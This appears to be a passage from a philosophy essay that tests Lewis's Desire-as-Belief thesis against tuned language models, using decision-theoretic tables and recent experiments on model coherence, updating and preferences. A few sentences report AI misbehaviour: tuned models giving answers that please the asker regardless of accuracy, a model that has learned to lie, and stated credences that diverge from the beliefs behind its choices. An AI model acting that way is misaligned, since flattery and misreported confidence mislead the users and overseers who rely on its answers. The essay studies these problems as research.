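This is the formula for the tuned distribution, so P' equals Q. When d = 0, the first condition requires b to be negative. Choosing a = 0 and b = −c gives V' = −1/V, and any other permitted choice of a and b only moves the zero of this scale or changes its unit. The table lists the seven propositions from worst to best.

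| Response given | P0 | V | Q | −1/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −5 |
| y1 or y2 | 0.80 | 0.3125 | 0.61 | −3.2 |
| y1 or y3 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.63 | −2.69 |
| y1, y2 or y3 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | −2.44 |
| y2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −2 |
| y2 or y3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.76 | −1.61 |
| y3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.39 | −1.25 |

The second row is a good check. Given that the response is y1 or y2, Q gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the average of −1/V is 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−2) = −3.2, which equals −1/0.3125. P0's weights would give an average of about −3.9, so −1/V obeys the averaging rule with Q but not with P0.

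The last column shows how many responses it takes on average to get a good one, with a minus sign because fewer is better. It takes five y1s, two y2s or 1.25 y3s. The original pair averages good responses per response over everything the reference model gives, while the new pair averages responses per good response, with the minus sign, over the good ones. Similarly, you can find which of two trips was faster by averaging either kilometres per hour over the hours or hours per kilometre over the kilometres.

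Q can serve as the credence behind these preferences, but the desirability function paired with it is neither Q nor V. A user of the tuned model who simply wants a good response combines Q with V, and so has different preferences. For that user, y2 is slightly worse than the tautology, but in the table it is better than the tautology by both V and −1/V.

Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian Utility*, reached the same pair by a different route. If utilities are positive, multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives a second probability distribution, which Nesov calls "shouldness". An event's expected utility is proportional to its shouldness divided by its probability. In the running example, shouldness is Q. As noted in a comment below the post, one can swap the two distributions if one also replaces utility with its negated inverse.

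Learning doesn't distinguish the pairs either. If one agent has P0 and V, another has Q and −1/V, and both conditionalize on the same news about the response, they will still rank the propositions that imply the news in the same order. Each agent's values for those propositions stay the same, and the new credences are related as the old ones were.

There is one restriction. Setting d to 0 requires V to be positive everywhere, because Q gives zero probability to anything that is certain to be bad. Finite rewards guarantee this for the responses themselves. But suppose the agent also has preferences about propositions such as "the model gives y3 and it is bad". These have a desirability of 0, so the transformation can't go all the way to Q, though it can come as close as one likes. In general,

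P' = d × P0 + (1 − d) × Q,

where Q, for propositions about goodness, means P0 conditional on G. If the agent's preferences concern only the responses and coin tosses unrelated to goodness, d can be anything from about −0.95 to 2.05, and the credence in y3 can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.57.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two credence functions can represent the same preferences but differ on which propositions are more probable. P0 and Q, for example, rank the three responses in opposite orders. The ratio of the credences of two equally desirable propositions never changes, however, because cV + d is the same for both. This is why impartiality can serve as a test for equal probability.

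### Desire-as-Belief on two representations

Rescaling desirabilities can break the equation V(A) = C(Å), so its defenders have to fix the zero and the unit of the scale. Hájek and Pettit observe that this isn't enough, because the credences are partly arbitrary too. They conclude that Desire-as-Belief, if true, would be partly an artefact of the numbers chosen, like the fact that water freezes at 0 degrees.

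In the running example, suppose the agent has credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 that y1, y2 and y3 would satisfy a particular user. Suppose also that whether each response would satisfy the user is independent of whether the others would and of which response the model gives. Let G be the proposition that the response given satisfies the user. The desirability of each response then equals the credence that it would satisfy the user, as Desire-as-Belief requires. Now set d to one half, so that the new credence function is the average of P0 and P0 conditional on G, and keep the value of a good response at 1 and that of a bad one at 0.

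| Response | Old desirability | Old credence that it would satisfy | New desirability | New credence that it would satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| y2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| y3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The preferences are the same, but the equation now fails for all three responses. A different zero and unit wouldn't help, because the new desirabilities and credences rise in different proportions. The desirabilities rise by 0.31 from y1 to y2 and by 0.16 from y2 to y3, while the credences rise by 0.29 and 0.25.

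Desire by Necessity does better. The new desirability of y3, 0.93, is the new credence in G given y3. By the averaging rule, this equality holds for every permitted pair, as long as G has a desirability of 1 and its negation 0. So all the representations agree that the agent desires y3 to the degree that y3 makes a good response likely, even though they disagree about the degree. To say that the agent desires y3 to the degree that the agent believes y3 to be good, we would also have to claim that one of the representations has the agent's real credences. Letting "good" change its meaning from pair to pair, as in the indexical reply, would only restore the easy kind of match that Lewis complained about.

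### What could fix the credences?

The theorem makes the credences unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV + d can then stay positive everywhere only if c is 0, which makes P' the same as P. Joyce thinks rational agents shouldn't have such preferences, partly because of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with ever larger and ever less probable prizes has infinite expected value. Broome replies that building the gamble means attaching chosen probabilities to outcomes, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow. He also points out that a desirability function with no limit in one direction needn't involve anything extreme. For example, −1/V falls without limit if there are responses whose probability of being good is as close to zero as one likes.

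Preferences alone determine credences only when desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. A language model with a maximum response length doesn't meet this condition. It has a finite number of responses, so their desirabilities have a highest and a lowest value. Desire-as-Belief can't apply when the condition is met, because it needs desirabilities between 0 and 1, and Broome shows that preferences without limits in either direction can't be put on a bounded scale.

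Joyce's own remedy is to assume a second ranking alongside the agent's preferences, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is in them, rather than derive beliefs from preferences. Villegas proved in 1964 that if such a ranking is orderly and every proposition divides finely enough, exactly one probability function fits it. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, combines axioms of this kind with Bolker's and a requirement that the two rankings cohere. The credences are then unique, and only the zero and unit of desirability are left undetermined.

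There are good reasons to think people have such a ranking. The hospital patient's preferences among the four possibilities fit a credence in recovery of 0.31 or 0.73 just as well as the original 0.52, but surely the patient has a view about whether recovery is more likely than not. Joyce argues that if rational agents had only the beliefs their preferences forced on them, someone with moderate desires could not compare the probabilities of very good and very bad things, but could if they cared more. Joyce finds this absurd, since a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

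For a language model, a single comparison would settle the choice between P0 and Q, because y1 is more probable than y3 under P0 and less probable under Q. A developer can ask the tuned model which of the two responses it is more likely to give. But its answer also comes from the tuned distribution, and tuning may have rewarded certain answers whether or not they were accurate. The answer would be better evidence if it agreed with many of the model's other judgements and decisions. Smolin and Wilder found this kind of consistency in highly capable models.

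Another approach is to add conditionals to the propositions an agent ranks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Richard Bradley obtained unique credences this way in 1998. For a language model, this would mean finding stable preferences about statements such as "if the user is a beginner, the model gives y1". Interpreting those preferences would bring back the disputes about what conditionals mean.

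Savage's theory adds gambles instead. Broome objects that some of these are causally impossible, since no coin toss can determine tomorrow's weather. The objection has less force for a language model, because a developer can let a coin decide which response a user gets. Suppose a fair coin decides between y1 and y3. An agent with the original pair values the toss at 0.5, the same as y2. On the −1/V scale, y1 is worth −5 and y3 is worth −1.25, so an even chance of each is worth about −3.1, which is worse than y2 at −2. To remain indifferent, the agent with Q has to give y3 a probability of 0.8. If heads selects y3, the agent's credence in heads is therefore 0.8, and it has to change to 0.2 if the developer swaps the sides of the coin.

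That agent is engaging in wishful thinking, and a few hundred tosses would show it. Savage rules out such agents by requiring, in effect, that the probability of heads not depend on what the agent stands to win. But *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's credences are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this, and without it infinitely many credence functions fit the same choices. The tosses are better evidence because they bear on whether a credence is accurate, which preferences can't show.

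We can check the responses themselves in a similar way. The tuned model gives y3 about 39 percent of the time, so anyone who knows this should have a credence of 0.39 that it will. For the reference model, which gives y3 20 percent of the time, the credence should be 0.20. These frequencies show which credence is accurate about each model, but not whether either model has that credence or which desirability goes with it. An observer who adopts Q because it is accurate has no reason to adopt −1/V as well.

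### Is the mixture a defect?

Nesov draws a more radical conclusion from the transformation. Because P and Q both only represent preferences, Nesov argues, there is "nothing inherently 'epistemic' about P", and an agent's probabilities are one half of its preferences. Abram Demski, who has also written about the transformation, agrees that probability and value are intertwined and mean little in isolation. On this view, a high probability may partly express how much an agent cares about what happens in a kind of world, and the mixture is a fact about agents, not a fault in Jeffrey's theory. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* also rejects "reductive utility", the view that an agent's preferences rest on a utility function over complete descriptions of the world. Jeffrey's theory doesn't need such a function, because it starts from comparisons between events.

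Nesov shows, however, that adjusting the utilities can't always recover a given set of preferences if the probabilities are wrong. In the running example, with coin tosses included, credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in y1, y2 and y3 are not a mixture of P0 and Q, so no desirabilities can make them fit the agent's preferences. A more cautious reading, from a discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, is that imprecision is built into the theory. The agent's credence in y3 would then be the whole range from 0 to 0.57.

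Joyce's argument counts against both readings. If the range were the agent's real state of belief, adding a few much better and much worse responses to the ranking would make the agent's opinion about y3 more precise, even if nobody had learned more about how often the model gives that response. One of Nesov's readers made a simpler objection, asking how it could be rational to choose one's beliefs to suit one's preferences.

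Nesov and Demski are right that preferences alone don't separate belief from value. But an agent's probabilities are also predictions, which can be badly calibrated, and the coin example shows that two pairs with identical preferences can differ in calibration. It is harder to say what would count as a wrong prediction when a probability concerns only an agent's own free choice, and some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that agents can sensibly have such probabilities. A language model's responses are an easier case, since a developer can sample them and count how often each occurs.

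## Does a language model meet the conditions of Lewis's proof?

The double reading closest to Lewis's thesis treats a tuned model as an agent whose credence that A would be good (Å) equals the desirability it assigns to A. Lewis's proof refutes this equation only for agents whose credences obey the probability axioms and change by conditionalization, and whose desirabilities obey the averaging rule. "Good" must also keep its meaning while the agents learn, and they must have some credence in each of the four combinations of truth values for A and Å. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on most of these conditions.

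Suppose a program sends a user y1, y2 or y3 with the running example's tuned probabilities of 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39, and a separate language model judges the responses. Keeping the two separate avoids the question of what credences an agent can have about its own choices. For y1, A is the proposition that the program sends y1, and Å is the proposition that y1 would satisfy this user. The model's credences that y1, y2 and y3 would satisfy the user are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, whichever response the program sends.

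### Measuring the two quantities

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) derive credences from next-token probabilities. They correct for irrelevant tokens, as mentioned earlier, by dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. Suppose a model is asked whether y3 would satisfy the user, and it gives 0.60 to "yes", 0.04 to other ways of assenting, 0.16 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.20 to evasions. Its credence that y3 would satisfy the user is then 0.64 ÷ 0.80 = 0.8.

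Hofweber and colleagues leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that p" so that a model's expressions of confidence can be checked separately against its credences. They say that their definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals, and would fail for a model that had learned to lie. Tuning creates a milder version of that problem, because a high probability of answering "yes" to "would it be good?" may partly reflect what pleases the person asking.

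An experimenter can measure desirabilities from the model's choices, on a scale where a response that is certain to satisfy the user has desirability 1 and one that is certain not to has desirability 0. The experimenter asks the model to choose between learning that the program is sending y3 and learning that a lottery will decide between those two responses. If the model picks each option half the time when the lottery's chance of the satisfying response is 0.8, the desirability of y3 is 0.8.

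Models that reason before answering complicate the first measurement. By the time such a model reaches "yes" or "no", its reasoning may have already settled the answer, giving one word a probability close to 1. Experimenters often ask for a number instead, so much of the recent evidence concerns stated probabilities. That evidence doesn't show that the probability of "yes" behaves equally well.

### Are the probabilities coherent?

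Hofweber and colleagues see no reason to expect coherence from a model that has only learned to predict text, since the text contradicts itself. Rewarding truthful answers provides a reason, because incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be. For example, credences of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p have a total squared error of 0.52 whether p is true or false, while credences of 0.5 in each have a total of 0.50. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth is. But tuning usually rewards other things besides truth, so this argument gives only a partial reason to expect coherence from a tuned model.

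Early results were discouraging. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's probability judgements about related events broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, concluded that models at the time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs.

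More recent results depend on how the experimenter asks the questions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent should consider fair but that together lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could construct Dutch books in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one dialogue, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

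Coherence within a dialogue is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the later ones fit. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) removed that possibility by putting related questions to each of seven newer models in separate calls. The questions were about records the models had been given, such as a news source's past accuracy. One question was how likely a claim was to be true. The others were how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful or careless. By the law of total probability, the answers to these other questions determine the answer to the first. The direct answer differed from the calculated one by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

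The other models did worse. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency, and found clear evidence of the latter in Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most of this inconsistency varied from item to item instead of shifting every answer in the same direction, so subtracting a constant wouldn't remove it.

The best models therefore come close to meeting this condition when every question comes with the same written evidence. Filbry and colleagues' questions about the future came with no such evidence, which may explain why the answers from separate chats were so inconsistent with each other, although their models were also older.

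### Does added text work like evidence?

A model can receive new information through text in its context or through training that changes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Adding text is the better candidate for conditionalization, because the probability of the next token is conditional on the text so far, and a longer context yields new conditional probabilities.

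But those probabilities are conditional on a string of words having appeared, not on what the words mean. If a user types "either the program is sending y1 or y1 would satisfy her", the model's probabilities may also reflect why someone would write that. This raises the same doubt about learning only "A or Å", although here the experimenter at least controls every word of the evidence.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests updating directly on token probabilities. In one example, the context says that the speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is a remark such as "I prefer reading social observers". The researchers measured how much more probable the remark was given one author than the other, which determines how far the odds between them should shift. They then compared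 this expected shift with the actual one. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between expected and actual shifts ranged from about 0.5 for the smallest models to 0.74 for the best. Every model moved in the right direction on average but not far enough. In the model closest to the ideal, a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters, each unit of expected change in the log-odds produced only 0.48 units of actual change. All these models were untuned, so the results can't show how tuning affects updating.

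Filbry and colleagues tested tuned models. In one task, a model had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from the results of up to six experiments, given the starting probabilities and all the statistical facts it needed. None of the models updated accurately without reasoning. The newer ones came close to the exact answer when they reasoned, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic.

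Filbry and colleagues also tested models on a game of twenty questions about animals. This task is more relevant to beliefs about goodness because it has no external standard for how strong each piece of evidence is. They checked each model's conclusions against its own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

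A Bayesian also can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. The average of the credences they might have after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is, must equal their present credence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language models violated this requirement on simple synthetic data. *Position* (2026) discusses one suggested cause, which is that models encode where each piece of text appears, so the order of the evidence can affect the conclusion even when it shouldn't.

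Training changes a model's weights, which Hofweber and colleagues regard as something done to the model from outside, not as its response to evidence. They report from a companion study that methods for editing beliefs through the weights fall far short of ideal Bayesian updating. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also hesitate to require consistency between a model's beliefs before and after its weights change. At the optimum, the tuned distribution equals the reference distribution conditional on a good response, but this describes how often the model gives each response. It doesn't imply that the model's answer to "would y1 satisfy this user?" has changed by conditionalization on anything.

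Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of Bayesian updating don't yet apply to language models, because it isn't clear what counts as evidence for one. Even if they are right, the threat to Desire-as-Belief remains, because the thesis covers every rational pair of credences and desirabilities, however the agent arrived at them. If a model's credences in one context are what conditionalization would produce from its credences in another, the conflict arises whether or not the model should have updated that way.

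### Does "good" keep its meaning?

Text can also change the standard a model applies. "The user is an expert" gives the model a fact, while "judge as a strict examiner would" tells it to use "good" differently. Lewis's proof concerns only the effect of learning facts, which is hard to separate from a change of standard when the text itself mentions goodness.

There is plenty of evidence that context shifts what models choose. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked models to divide money between themselves and another party. Most offered close to an even split. When the researchers hid the social setting, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more. Moods have large effects too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told a small Qwen3 model to feel afraid, and it almost stopped gambling, whatever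 the odds.

Neither experiment directly tests whether "good" changes its meaning. A currency exchange is a different situation from a gift, and an agent with constant values might treat them differently. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a model's standard stays constant just because its weights do. An experimenter can reduce the risk of a shift by writing out the standard and repeating it in every context, and can check for one by asking about something the news shouldn't affect. For example, if the news concerns only y1, the credence that y2 would satisfy the user should stay at 0.5.

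### Do the desirabilities average?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 23 models' preferences among 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented the descriptions in pairs, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and repeated each comparison with the order swapped. They looked for the utilities that best predicted the choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

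The researchers also compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes, and found that the gap was smaller in larger models. Some lotteries came with stated probabilities, while others were uncertain events such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". The utility of that event was roughly the average of the utilities of each possible candidate's winning. This is close to what Jeffrey's rule requires, because the weights have to be the model's own credences that each candidate wins, given that a Democrat wins.

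Later studies found a similar pattern, with exceptions. Tak and colleagues tested four standard axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, and found that models violated them less often when they reasoned first. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that models' choices between gambles and sure amounts largely tracked expected value, but that most models usually took the sure amount when the options had equal expected value. Prospect theory, which allows people to weight probabilities unevenly and to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, gave the best fit for eight of nine models. Uneven weights break the averaging rule, so a model that uses them could appear to violate Desire-as-Belief for that reason alone.

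*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports two further problems. Models often favoured an option because of its position in the list, and adding a third option that was clearly worse than another could change their preference between the original two. An experimenter can avoid the second problem by offering only two options at a time, and can average out the first by presenting each pair in both orders.

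Even if a model's choices obey the averaging rule, the credences behind them may differ from those it reports. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for such a difference in four kinds of medical diagnosis. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Their test makes no assumption about the model's utilities, and it allows for an agent that weighs expected utility against departing from a default policy, as training with a KL penalty does. If the reported probability contains all the model's information about the patient, then someone who has that probability shouldn't be able to predict the patient's true condition any better by also learning the model's decision.

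Knowing the model's decision did help predict the patient's condition in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. The effect was fairly small for the strongest models. Knowing the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. In most combinations, the models chose actions suited to the condition more often when they reported a higher probability of it. So a strong model's stated credences describe the beliefs behind its choices fairly well but not completely, and this gap alone could produce a small mismatch between V(A) and C(Å).

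### Are all four combinations possible?

The last condition looks easy to meet. The final step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so the model's credence in any proposition, as Hofweber and colleagues define credence, is never exactly 0 or 1. But the size of the conflict depends on n, the model's credence that A and Å are both false. Learning "A or Å" raises the credence in Å by C(Å) × n ÷ (1 − n). For y1, n is about 0.60, and the credence in Å rises from 0.20 to 0.51. If a model had independent credences of 0.98 in each of A and Å, n would be 0.0004, and the rise would be too small to detect.

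Tuning often makes models overconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found. A model that is nearly certain about everything resembles the opinionated agent for whom Desire-as-Belief holds trivially. It could pass a test of the equation in many contexts just because new evidence barely changes its probabilities.

### The dilemma

A model that meets all five conditions can't keep its desirability for A equal to its credence that A is good in every context, because some text it might receive will make the two differ. Lewis's proof doesn't apply to a model that fails one of the conditions, but the failure usually weakens the case for calling the numbers credences and desirabilities. If a model's answers to related questions are inconsistent, or don't respond properly to evidence, it is less clear that its probability of "yes" is a degree of belief.

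The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first, because nobody meets these standards perfectly. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, all matters of degree, for an internal state of a model to count as a belief. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. People have incoherent beliefs too, and attributing beliefs to them is still useful. On this view, a roughly coherent model has rough credences, and a defender of the double reading could say that these are enough.

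That seems right as a claim about belief, but the equation still fails. If a model comes close to meeting the conditions, the two sides of the equation will still differ by nearly as much as the proof predicts. The news about y1 should move the model's credence in Å by 0.31, while the average inconsistency that Potash found in the best models was below 0.02. The two sides also differ if the model updates too little. Suppose it moves only 0.48 times as far as it should in log-odds, like the largest Qwen model that Imran and colleagues tested. Its credence that y1 would satisfy the user would still rise from 0.20 to 0.33, although the desirability of y1 ought to stay at 0.20.

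*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a method for extracting coherent probabilities from a model's internal representations rather than its answers, and suggests that some information is lost when a model puts its judgements into words. Because the method imposes the probability axioms, the coherence of the results isn't itself evidence that the model has coherent beliefs. But if these probabilities are the model's real credences, they meet Lewis's first condition better than its answers do, which makes it harder to argue that the proof doesn't apply to the model.

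A defender might instead take the interpretive view that a model's beliefs and desires are whatever makes best sense of its behaviour. When behaviour is noisy, several interpretations may fit about equally well, and one of them might keep V(A) equal to C(Å). Choosing that interpretation because it keeps them equal would assume what the defender needs to show. To support the thesis, the defender would have to measure the credence and the desirability separately and find that they still changed together.

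### A direct test

Searches have found no published experiment that does this. The closest is by Yamin and colleagues, who measured beliefs and choices in separate contexts but didn't ask about goodness or add news of the kind in Lewis's proof. An experimenter could extend their design with the program that sends y1, y2 or y3. The context would state how often the program sends each response, describe the user and the responses, and define what counts as satisfying the user.

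The experimenter would first measure C(Å) and V(A) for one response, each in a fresh copy of the context, so that neither answer could influence the other. They would then add the sentence "At least one of these is true: the program is sending y1, or y1 would satisfy this user" and measure both again. The table gives the results that conditionalization and the averaging rule predict for each response when its corresponding sentence is added.

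| Response | C(A) before | C(Å) and V(A) before | C(Å) after | V(A) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| y2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| y3 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

These changes are large enough to measure. In log-odds, the credence in Å should rise by 1.4 for y1 and by 0.9 for y3. When Potash reworded questions, the variation had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.64, depending on the model, and averaging over several wordings would reduce it. The experimenter should also try two other sentences. An irrelevant sentence of the same length should leave the credence in Å unchanged, and "the program is sending y1, or y1 would not satisfy this user" should lower it.

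A model that matched the predictions in the table would satisfy the equation before the news and violate it afterwards. If neither number changed, the model would probably have ignored the sentence, and we would learn little about desire from the result.

The result would be hardest to interpret if both numbers for y1 rose to 0.51. The model might have valued y1 by the causal measure U, which can rise with C(Å) after such news without contradicting Lewis, so the result would not clearly support Desire-as-Belief. By that measure, making the program send y1 would be worth 0.51, even though the news that it is sending y1 should still be worth only 0.20.

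Asking the model which fact it would rather learn, not which it would rather bring about, makes this confusion less likely. Asking it how likely y1 is to satisfy the user, given that the program is sending y1, would help to detect the confusion. An answer of 0.20 would suggest that the model had conditionalized correctly but valued y1 causally. An answer of 0.51 would suggest that it had taken the sentence as evidence for y1 even supposing that the program was sending y1, which conditionalization doesn't allow.
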